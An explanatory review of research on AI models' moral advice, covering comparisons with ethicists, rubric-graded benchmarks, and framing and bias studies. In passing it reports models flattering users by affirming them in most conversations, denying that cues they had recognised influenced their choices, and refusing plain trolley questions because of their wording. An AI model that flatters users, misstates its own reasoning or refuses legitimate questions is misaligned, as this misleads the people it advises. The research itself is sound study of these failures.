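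In medicine, experts and laypeople have disagreed about AI advice. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which both groups compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep with those of sleep specialists. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful. Professionals found them more empathetic but thought the specialists' answers were more helpful. This result doesn't automatically carry over to ethics, but it shows why 11 experts are too few to settle the question.

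An experiment could separate style from substance by having a model rewrite Appiah's columns in its own prose without changing his reasons or conclusions. Readers would compare the original column, the rewrite and the model's own advice. If they liked the rewrite as much as the model's advice, and both more than the original, the model's advantage would come from its prose. If they preferred the model's advice to the rewrite, they would be responding to the model's recommendations or reasons. Kilov and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for their own study.

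### Newer models

The models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and Garcia and colleagues' GPT-3.5 models are even older. Meincke and colleagues told Knowledge at Wharton that they would be curious whether repeating the studies now would change their results.

A new model might well win by a larger margin, but that alone would not show that its ethics had improved, since it might also write better. People who use chatbots every day may also recognize AI prose more easily than people did in 2023, and if they can tell which answers the AI wrote, the test is no longer blind.

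In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report that grading rubrics written by three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 84% to 89% of the considerations in philosophers' rubrics for the same dilemmas, according to a model judge. This is evidence about what the models know, but it doesn't show whether ethicists would prefer their advice.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5 in live conversation. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those with an adviser were told whether it was an AI or a human, but about a third of those with a human adviser doubted that they were talking to a human.

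Participants rated ChatGPT nearly a full standard deviation above the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice. Unlike Meincke and colleagues' readers, participants were not put off by knowing that they were talking to an AI. But the human advisers wrote only 65 words per conversation on average, compared with ChatGPT's 525. They were also other paid participants rather than ethicists, who would be much harder to beat.

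ChatGPT was also more agreeable, affirming what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. With both kinds of adviser, participants who thought the adviser was repeating their own opinion tended to find it less manipulative. This kind of flattery is a serious concern for someone asking a chatbot about their own life, but less of a concern in the newspaper studies, where the raters read replies to somebody else's letter.

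Despite the high ratings, there was no statistically significant difference in how much participants pledged to charity. The average was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the views of the person it was advising.

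## Can ethical advice be graded as right or wrong?

Some ethical advice is plainly wrong, such as advice to blackmail a neighbor over a parking space. On harder questions competent people disagree, so some researchers grade how well an answer handles the relevant considerations instead of what it recommends. One of the most ambitious tests of this kind, from 2025, seemed to show that AI models were mediocre at handling those considerations. A 2026 reanalysis makes a good case that much of the shortfall came from how philosophers had written the marking criteria, but it doesn't show that models reason about ethics as well as philosophers do.

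### Are there moral experts?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in a 1972 article, *Moral Experts*, that some people are experts in ethics. Moral philosophers know the concepts and arguments, have practice in spotting bad inferences, and can think full time about questions that other people have to fit around a job. If a family is deciding whether to move a father with dementia into a care home that he once said he would hate, an ethicist should know the arguments about whether his earlier wishes still count. The ethicist should also notice if the family's reason for overriding those wishes would justify something the family would never accept.

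Philosophers who know all the arguments still disagree about euthanasia and eating meat, so knowing the arguments doesn't guarantee a right answer. Philosophers may not be especially consistent either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which some hypothetical dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

Sarah McGrath, another philosopher, points out that we have no independent way to check a supposed moral expert's record. Someone who knows no meteorology can identify a good weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather. There is no similar way to check whether a woman was right to report her brother's tax fraud. If two ethicists disagree about her case, she has to choose between them using her own moral judgment, which is what she wanted help with.

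These are good reasons to doubt that anyone's verdicts deserve special trust, but weaker reasons to doubt that some people are better at finding considerations and exposing bad arguments, because the person getting the advice can often confirm that kind of help. The woman may not have thought about her brother's employees, but once an adviser mentions them she can see that they matter. This has limits, since laypeople in Kilov and colleagues' experiment rated philosophers' analyses no higher than the public's. Alison Hills has argued that people should aim to understand why an action is wrong, not just take an expert's word for it. If she is right, an adviser's reasons matter at least as much as the verdict.

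### Good advice without moral competence

A model can give good advice and still lack moral competence, because it may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. Suppose a model tells a nurse to report a colleague who is stealing painkillers. It may have weighed the danger to patients, or it may have learned that letters about theft at work usually get this reply. The difference would show only in an unusual case. If the colleague had taken her own prescription out of a shared cupboard, a model following the pattern might still say to report her.

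*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford class slides on the article, includes a picture of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Haas and colleagues call for adversarial tests, which try to catch this kind of imitation, and for confirmatory tests. They also see difficulties in how many moral and non-moral considerations can bear on a decision and in the different values held by people who use the same model.

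A student named in the slides reasonably wonders whether we could prove that humans are morally competent by the standard the article sets for models. People often give good advice out of habit, and a test that most sensible adults would fail is a poor way to find out whether a model matches them.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' ethical competence. In 52 of them (75%), researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference answer, often one supplied by online workers or experts. Researchers tested whether a judgment fell within a reasonable range in only ten papers, and in none did they check whether the reasons a model gave had actually led to its verdict.

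Snoswell and colleagues object that on most complex moral problems there is no single reference answer to compare with. Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because a majority can contradict itself even when each voter is consistent. Suppose three people consider the tax-fraud letter:

| | Is the fraud serious? | Must one report serious fraud, even by family? | Should she report her brother? |
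|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

To get full marks on an answer key based on these votes, a model would have to contradict itself by answering that the fraud is serious, that one must report serious fraud, and that she shouldn't report it.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead hold a model to the standards we hold one another to in a society where people disagree. It should give verdicts within an acceptable range, be able to justify them, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. On this view, a grader can mark the blackmail advice wrong but can't mark down a thoughtful answer to the tax-fraud letter just for reaching the less popular conclusion.

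### Scoring an answer with a rubric

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades a model's reasoning without prescribing a verdict. In 59% of its 1,000 dilemmas the model advises somebody, and in the rest it has to decide what to do itself. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had a doctorate. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and another reviewed the list. A model judge, GPT-oss-120b, marks whether each answer meets each criterion.

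In one published example, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has minutes to decide whether to go on. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows mild confusion and slow reactions. Maya, a physiologist and Alex's close friend, thinks the team can continue safely while she monitors him. If they turn back, they lose the season's only chance to collect data that might help treat hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body.

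The rubric for this case has 18 positive criteria worth 45 points in total and two negative ones worth 6 in total. An answer earns points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids, and its score is the share of the 51 points it earns. The table groups the criteria and scores an imaginary answer that sets out the dilemma well and recommends turning back, but misses some details.

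| What the criteria look for | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out the dilemma and weighs the competing values (5 criteria) | 13 | 13 |
| Mentions the burden of caring for Alex, the lost funding and the damage to the researchers' reputations (3) | 6 | 6 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion that follows from the reasoning and fits the stated values (3) | 8 | 8 |
| Mentions that turning back could delay treatments for hypoxia (1) | 3 | 0 |
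| Notes that Alex is the strongest climber, so his illness is a warning for the others (2) | 5 | 0 |
| Notes that going on could harm both the project and the leader's reputation (2) | 5 | 0 |
| Notes that Maya wants to continue and that doing so may respect her view (2) | 5 | 0 |
| Avoids claiming that one option is universally correct (1) | 3 | 3 |
| Avoids recommending that Alex stay behind with Maya (1) | 3 | 3 |
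| **Total** | **51** | **33** |

The answer scores 33/51, or 65%. (This follows the scoring rule as Zhu and Lazar describe it. The formula printed in the original paper seems to contain a mistake, since taken literally it would add points for leaving Alex behind.) An empty answer would score 12%, because it avoids both errors.

Suppose an expedition doctor says to turn back at once. The doctor explains that confusion at high altitude can be a sign of brain swelling, which can kill unless the climber descends, and that no data are worth that risk. This may be the best advice the leader could get. It meets perhaps four of the positive criteria and avoids both errors, so it scores 17 points, or 33%. The rubric has no criterion about how dangerous the symptoms are, and a thorough answer that told the team to push on could score 100%.

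Chiu and colleagues designed the rubrics to be neutral between the two sides of a dilemma. To check this, they had experts write high-quality analyses for both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 53% and 55%, with no significant difference. This is reassuring if both choices really are defensible. It also means that the score measures how fully and clearly an answer works through a dilemma, not whether the advice is right.

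The judge seems adequate compared with people, though neither the judge nor the experts are very reliable. Experts labeled 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria, and the researchers measured agreement by F1, which here combines agreement on the yeses with agreement on the noes. The judge, GPT-oss-120b, scored 77 out of 100 against an expert's labels, and a second expert scored 75. If two experts say yes equally often, an F1 of 75 means their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

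### What the models scored

Fourteen models from 2025 averaged 72%. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, did best with 78%. GPT-5 scored 73% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66%. The models were good at avoiding harmful advice, satisfying 85% of the criteria in that category. They were weakest at explaining how different considerations fit together, where they satisfied 65%.

These numbers come from the paper's appendix and are for the models' answers. The paper's main results are for their thinking traces, the notes a model produces before it answers, and the average score on those was only 55%. For many commercial models, only a summary of the trace is available, which can make a model look much worse than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36% on its traces and 74% on its answers. The appendix is the better guide for judging advice, because people who want advice read the answer.

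Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues report a second score, the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first on this measure with 30.6, because its answers averaged only 2,069 characters, and Qwen3-235B drops to 12.9. The correction is severe, since a model could nearly double its score by halving the length of its answers. But the ranking depends so much on how length is treated that it is poor evidence of which model reasons best.

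A model's results in mathematics and coding did little to predict how well its answers would do here. The correlations with four well-known tests of general ability ranged from −0.12 to 0.43. With so few models, a true correlation as high as 0.7 could still produce the larger figure, so this is weak evidence that the abilities are separate. It is still a reason not to assume that a model good at proofs will be good at ethics.

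Chiu and colleagues also tested whether a model's reasoning affects its choice, which none of the papers in the survey had done. When they replaced three models' thinking with an expert's argument for the opposite action, the models changed their choice 81% to 92% of the time. When the expert's argument supported the original choice, they changed it at most 10% of the time. The reasoning therefore seems to affect the choice, though this may not be a good sign. A competent adviser should respond to good reasons, but one who can be talked into either side of most dilemmas may have no settled priorities.

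### Did the philosophers' criteria ask too much?

Zhu and Lazar think the original test understates what models can do. A good answer to a dilemma is selective, so leaving out a consideration doesn't show that the writer was unaware of it. They therefore had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had, and used a model judge to check how many of the philosophers' points those rubrics covered.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its rubrics (%) | Score of its ordinary answers (%) |
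|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The small models make these results hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B has about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is small enough to run on a phone, yet its rubrics covered nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have absorbed a lot of moral knowledge and that later training determines how well they use it. Alternatively, the judge may have accepted loose matches, for example by counting a vague criterion such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" as covering several of the philosophers' specific points.

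One could test this by giving the judge a rubric that the model had written for a different dilemma. If the judge still found that it covered 60% of the philosophers' points, the figures in the table would mean much less. Zhu and Lazar report no such control. They did use software to compare the rubrics by meaning, and it found a close match for only 53.5% of the philosophers' points. That method is crude and, as they say, can miss a match when two sentences express the same concern differently. But the gap between 53.5% and 89% shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

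Longer lists don't explain the high coverage. GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with 23 for the philosophers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 23 and still covered 83.6% of the philosophers' points.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made, a ratio of 2.26. They chose dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add, which should bias the ratio in the humans' favor. However, 59% of the models' extra points fell into two categories covering practical wisdom, framing and the limits of one's knowledge. One example is connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Without those categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The philosophers were slightly ahead on consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 extra points to 878.

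One dilemma is about a music journalist deciding whether to write an anniversary feature on a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's rubric included the points that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that being a lifelong fan could bias the journalist's decision, and the suggestion to consult an editor. All four points are useful, and it would be hard to say which pair is better.

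### Rewriting the criteria

Zhu and Lazar's strongest argument is that many of the criteria are worded too narrowly. The philosophers' instructions said that a criterion should describe something most good answers would include, not just one line of argument. But in a case about refusing medication, for example, an answer had to explain that refusal would leave the therapist unsure how to proceed, which a sensible answer could easily leave out.

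GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrote those it classified as too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria. The criterion about the therapist became a broader point about how refusing medication could affect treatment and future care. When the judge marked the same answers against the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

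Scores were bound to rise once the criteria became easier to meet, but the rise does not show whether the old criteria were unfairly hard or the new ones are too easy. Another of the philosophers' criteria required answers to point out that ignoring a therapist's advice could set a bad precedent. Its replacement requires them to consider the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the reasons for hesitating, which is a different and more obvious point. The average score of three of the strongest models on the altered criteria rose from 58.5% to 96.3%, and a criterion that almost every answer meets is little help in judging who reasons well.

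Models also did the rewriting, reviewing and marking, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the models that scored higher afterward. These models may simply be biased toward the general style in which models write. Zhu and Lazar reply that they chose GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest of three possible judges, and that a model from another company reviewed its work. In a separate check, all three judges rated the philosophers' criteria as less general than those of any of 14 models.

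But the judges agreed less about which criteria were at fault. The three unanimously rejected only 23.8% of the philosophers' criteria, far fewer than the 44% that GPT-5.4 and Gemini changed. If the gain is proportional to the number of criteria rewritten, changing only those 23.8% would have raised the average by about ten points, to 81%. This rough estimate suggests that a more cautious rewrite would still produce a good part of the improvement. The result would be more convincing if philosophers had approved the new wording. RIET Lab, which tested twelve leading models on applying moral principles, also concludes that output format and its framing of the task explain a large share of the low scores.

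Zhu and Lazar concede that writing a rubric and giving advice are different tasks, and that rubrics can't yet test whether a recommendation follows logically from the analysis. They also say that unless people do the same analysis, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a human's.

The 30 dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues used to check for neutrality allow a rough comparison between experts and models. The experts' best analyses scored 53% and 55%, below all 14 models' answers, assuming the researchers put both on the same scale. Length probably does not fully explain the gap, since the experts wrote about 500 words, or roughly 3,000 characters, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63% with about 2,000 characters.

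These scores don't show that models reason better than philosophers, because the experts covered only 30 dilemmas and one group had to defend a conclusion assigned at random. But trained philosophers get little more than half marks for work that they consider good, so a model's score of 72% is hardly evidence that it is bad at moral reasoning.

### Finding what matters in a messy case

The Himalayan dilemma gives the model nearly every fact it needs and few it doesn't, which rarely happens with real problems. Snoswell and colleagues say that writing up a case so neatly does 99% of the work for the model, so the test covers only the last 1%. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to pick out the morally relevant parts.

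Kilov and colleagues tried to test the missing skill by scoring answers separately for identifying the relevant facts, judging their importance, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognizing what information is missing. GPT-4o lost its lead over the public at identifying relevant facts when those facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. Seth Lazar co-wrote this study, the survey and the more optimistic reanalysis. According to the reanalysis, a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier settings.

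Advisers especially need to notice when they are missing information. Before answering the expedition leader, a good adviser might ask how high the team is and whether Alex can walk in a straight line, but the rubric gives no credit for asking. Only three of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether models can identify when they need more information, partly because most tests allow only one reply.

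Some researchers use problems that people have described in their own words. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who gave seven models more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts are messier than a philosopher's dilemma, but they contain only what the writer chose to mention.

### When a profession has written down the answer

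In some fields, a professional body or regulator has already settled certain ethical questions, so a tester can grade answers against its rules without asking which reply readers prefer or settling a dispute between moral theories. For example, the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids a psychologist from having a sexual relationship with a former client for at least two years after therapy ends. If a psychologist asks about doing so after 18 months and a model says it's fine as long as both people consent, the answer is wrong under the code.

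The same code is much harder to use as an answer key after two years. Such a relationship is then allowed only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist has to show that it isn't exploitative, given facts such as how long the therapy lasted and the client's mental state. Competent psychologists could disagree about a particular case. A test limited to the clear part of the code would be easy to mark, but it would leave out the questions on which people most need advice.

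In reproductive medicine, the correct answer can depend on the country. British law bans choosing an embryo's sex for non-medical reasons. In the United States, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics committee leaves clinics to decide whether to offer the service. A model that told a patient "your clinic may decide" would be right in Chicago but wrong in London. If the question doesn't include the patient's location, the best response is to ask for it.

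A high score on such a test shows that a model knows a profession's rules and can apply them. This matters because a clinician who breaks the rules can harm patients and lose a license. But a high score doesn't show that the rules are right. Professional bodies revise their codes, sometimes because members have persuaded them that an old rule was unjust. A model graded against the old code would have lost points for agreeing with those members before the code changed.

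## Does the wording of a dilemma change the model's advice?

You can tell that a chatbot's advice is inconsistent without knowing which advice is right. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. You could ask the chatbot "Should I leave the call to help?" or "Should I stay on the call instead of helping?" If it answers "no" to both, it has advised you both to stay and to leave, and at most one of these can be good advice. Researchers call this a framing effect, which is a change in the answer caused by wording or detail that should make no difference.

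The wording of a moral dilemma often changes an AI model's answer, and some of these framing effects were stronger in models from 2024 than in people. Larger models and models that reason before answering are usually less biased, but some of the newest models still have large biases.

A model can give the same harmful advice however a question is worded, so consistency alone doesn't make advice good. Fixing one inconsistency can also leave others in place. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to argue about moral questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% after, but the trained model accepted the user's slant on a problem slightly more often.

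### Answering "no" to both questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. The test had 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. It also had nine collective-action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group.

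According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The models showed an exaggerated form of omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm they cause more harshly than equal harm they allow.

In the collective-action problems, the models seemed more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

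The models were also biased toward answering "no". In a later experiment, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked people and models either whether to do something or whether not to do it. Switching the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points, roughly two to seven times as much. With a gap of 30 points, a model might advise 65 out of 100 people to help a roommate when asked one way, but only 35 when asked the other way.

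To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and someone rating an answer to one wording can't see that another wording would have produced the opposite advice. This is good evidence about Llama, but other companies' training may have different effects.

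Part of the effect of wording may have little to do with ethics. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models tend to answer "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing with the question.

### The injured deer

In the roommate example, only the wording changes. To test for omission bias, researchers also have to change what happens if the person does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer is suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend will kill it only if the driver says to, and in the other the friend will kill it unless the driver objects.

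| Ask the friend to kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | What the two answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly |
| No | Yes | The deer goes on suffering |
| No | No | The driver does nothing (omission bias) |
| Yes | Yes | The driver steps in (action bias) |

Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs like this one. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. In all three model families where they compared two sizes, the larger model had a lower rate. Llama 3.1's rate was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion.

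Gemini's low figure is misleading because the model also answered "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs. The larger Llama model was more consistent, favoring the same outcome in 84.4% of pairs, compared with 71.0% for Gemini.

These rates are for unusually contentious cases. Lee and colleagues had a model answer 657 pairs from the standpoint of five moral theories and kept the pairs on which the theories clearly favored different outcomes. The eight models averaged about 30% omission bias on those pairs, but 17% on a random sample from the full set.

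Answering "no" to both deer questions is also not strictly a contradiction. Many philosophers think that causing harm differs morally from allowing it, and a driver might reasonably be unwilling to order the deer killed but see no reason to stop a friend from killing it. Another of Lee and colleagues' examples is harder to defend. A model with omission bias might advise a patient to go ahead with an operation already scheduled, but advise an identical patient not to schedule one.

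### Irrelevant details

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short, unrelated story before each moral question, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. Even when the question had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. On a different set of questions, unpleasant stories made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call everyday behavior wrong.

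Most of Llama's 30-point drop seems to come from adding any extra text. Across the models, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by at most nine points more than neutral stories, such as one about getting ready for work. Gemma's shift did depend on the story's mood.

Both are very small models. GPT-4.1 showed smaller effects, and Shaw and colleagues say it isn't clear how well their results apply to more powerful models. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) also reports larger shifts in smaller models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

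It can be hard to say which details are irrelevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), extra context about consequences, emotions or relationships typically made models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose an action that broke a moral rule. Some of those shifts may be reasonable, since breaking a promise to meet a friend, for example, is easier to justify if your child has just fallen ill.

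Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, avoided much of this difficulty by rewriting 2,939 Reddit posts without changing the underlying conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, because the models' verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited posts changed between runs. Changing the point of view, for example by calling the writer "the main person", altered 24.3% of verdicts.

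The format of the task mattered even more. Across three formats, one of which gave the model the post without instructions, a model's verdicts all matched in 35.7% of cases. This figure probably overstates the instability, because some of the mismatches must come from sorting the free-form answers into five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of those answers agreed on only 66.1%.

### Pushing a model in opposite directions

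Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to sway models in opposite directions. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, they asked five models, including GPT-5.2, to choose which of two groups to save from death, once with no cue, once with a cue favoring the first group and once with a matching cue favoring the second. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name. They also adapted two existing tests in the same way.

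On average, the cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the test. Rerunning the same question without a cue changed the results by only 1 to 2.5 points. In one extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose a group 47% of the time with no cue, but adding a sentence saying which group a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favor moved that to 2% or 95%, depending on which group it named.

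Testing a model with cues that favor each side can reveal a leaning that a test without cues misses. Suppose a model chooses to save the young and the old equally often. If a cue favoring the young shifts its choices toward the young by 30 percentage points, but a matching cue favoring the old shifts its choices toward the old by only five, the model is less neutral than it looked. Blandfort and colleagues found a significant imbalance in about 40% of the apparently neutral cases on two of their three tests.

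On the task of choosing whom to save, 17.7% of the significant shifts backfired, meaning they went against the cue. When the researchers asked the models about a sample of these cases, 78% of the time the models recognized the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. So a model's explanation of its advice may be wrong.

Some of the shifts in this study are defensible. A model choosing between saving three men and three women has little else to go on, and may arguably break the tie by following the user's preference. A cue that changes a judgment about who behaved badly is more worrying. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed a post's writer more when the post included a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and that adding self-justification often backfired. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) likewise reports that social framing alone can shift moral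 judgments, including in harmful directions.

### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

Utilitarians judge an action by its effect on overall well-being, so they would generally sacrifice one person to save five. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) argue that ChatGPT became more utilitarian as its reasoning improved. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path.

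Across 1,000 requests per dilemma, GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never advised pushing the man, while o1-mini advised it 40.1% of the time and refused to answer another 33.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues used only one prompt for each dilemma. The trolley prompt named the problem, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and limited the reply to "Yes or No" and a death toll.

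Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, identifies three faults in this prompt:

- It names the dilemma without describing it, so the model may draw on what it has memorized about a famous problem.
- "Should I" sounds like a request for advice about killing someone, which can trigger a safety refusal.
- "Yes" always comes before "No", and models can favor an option because of its position.

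Himmelreich changed these features one at a time and tested two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, and two models that answer directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of answers in favor of pulling the lever.

| Version of the trolley question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
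| With a full description | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Is it morally permissible" instead of "Should I" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to the original prompt 69% of the time, so its low score came more from these responses than from opposition to pulling the lever. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, answered "yes" every time, so the trolley result doesn't support the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

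Himmelreich mainly blames the refusals on "Should I", but adding a description also removed them, even though the question apparently still used those words. The two phrasings also aren't equivalent, since someone can consistently think that pulling the lever is permissible without thinking that you should pull it.

The footbridge result partly survives. With a full description, o3-mini said to push the man 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. However, GPT-4o-mini called pushing him permissible 92% of the time. (This is weak evidence of its moral views, since on the trolley problem it said "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".)

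These models differ in more than whether they reason, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A larger study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), also suggests that o1-mini was unusual. It tested 52 models on unavoidable car accidents, and o1-mini almost always saved the larger group, while the full o1, also a reasoning model, behaved much like GPT-4o. But the study labeled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" throughout, and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing such labels to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter a model's answers.

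Even the same prompt can give different results on different days. GPT-4o's answer was to pull the lever 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time on March 14, although the model's version number was the same. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters caused the difference.

### Do newer models do better?

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When a model answers "no" to "Do you approve?", the answer may reflect disapproval of the action, a bias toward the word "no" or a bias toward whichever option comes last. Huang varied the question, the order of the options and the labels separately to distinguish these causes.

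Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall bias with its reasoning turned off, though some of its data were incomplete. When the prompt listed "yes" first, the model supported a course of action 91 percentage points less often if supporting it meant saying "yes" than if it meant saying "no". When "no" came first, the gap was 49 points, as inferred from Huang's figures. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, measures the model's bias toward the word "no". Half the difference between them, 21 points, measures its bias toward the last option. Turning on reasoning reduced the 91-point gap by 70 points.

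GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on the same test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model supported a course of action 42 points more often when that meant agreeing with the question's proposal. Reasoning reduced the gap to 22 points. Claude Opus 5 did much better at its maximum reasoning setting, where all its biases were small.

Huang found at least one significant bias in every model and setting. With around ten measurements for each, one or two significant results could appear by chance, but biases of 42 or 70 points are far too large to be explained that way. The newest models were not consistently the least biased. Huang's panel does not include GPT-6 Astra.

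The results are more reassuring when models answer in their own words, as they usually do when people ask for advice. In Huang's tests, the models chose a course of action in 97.5% of these free-form answers, and their decisions closely matched their ratings on numerical scales. But Huang's prompts presented both options evenly. A question like "Should I stay on the call?" is already slanted, and a free-form answer may not correct for that.

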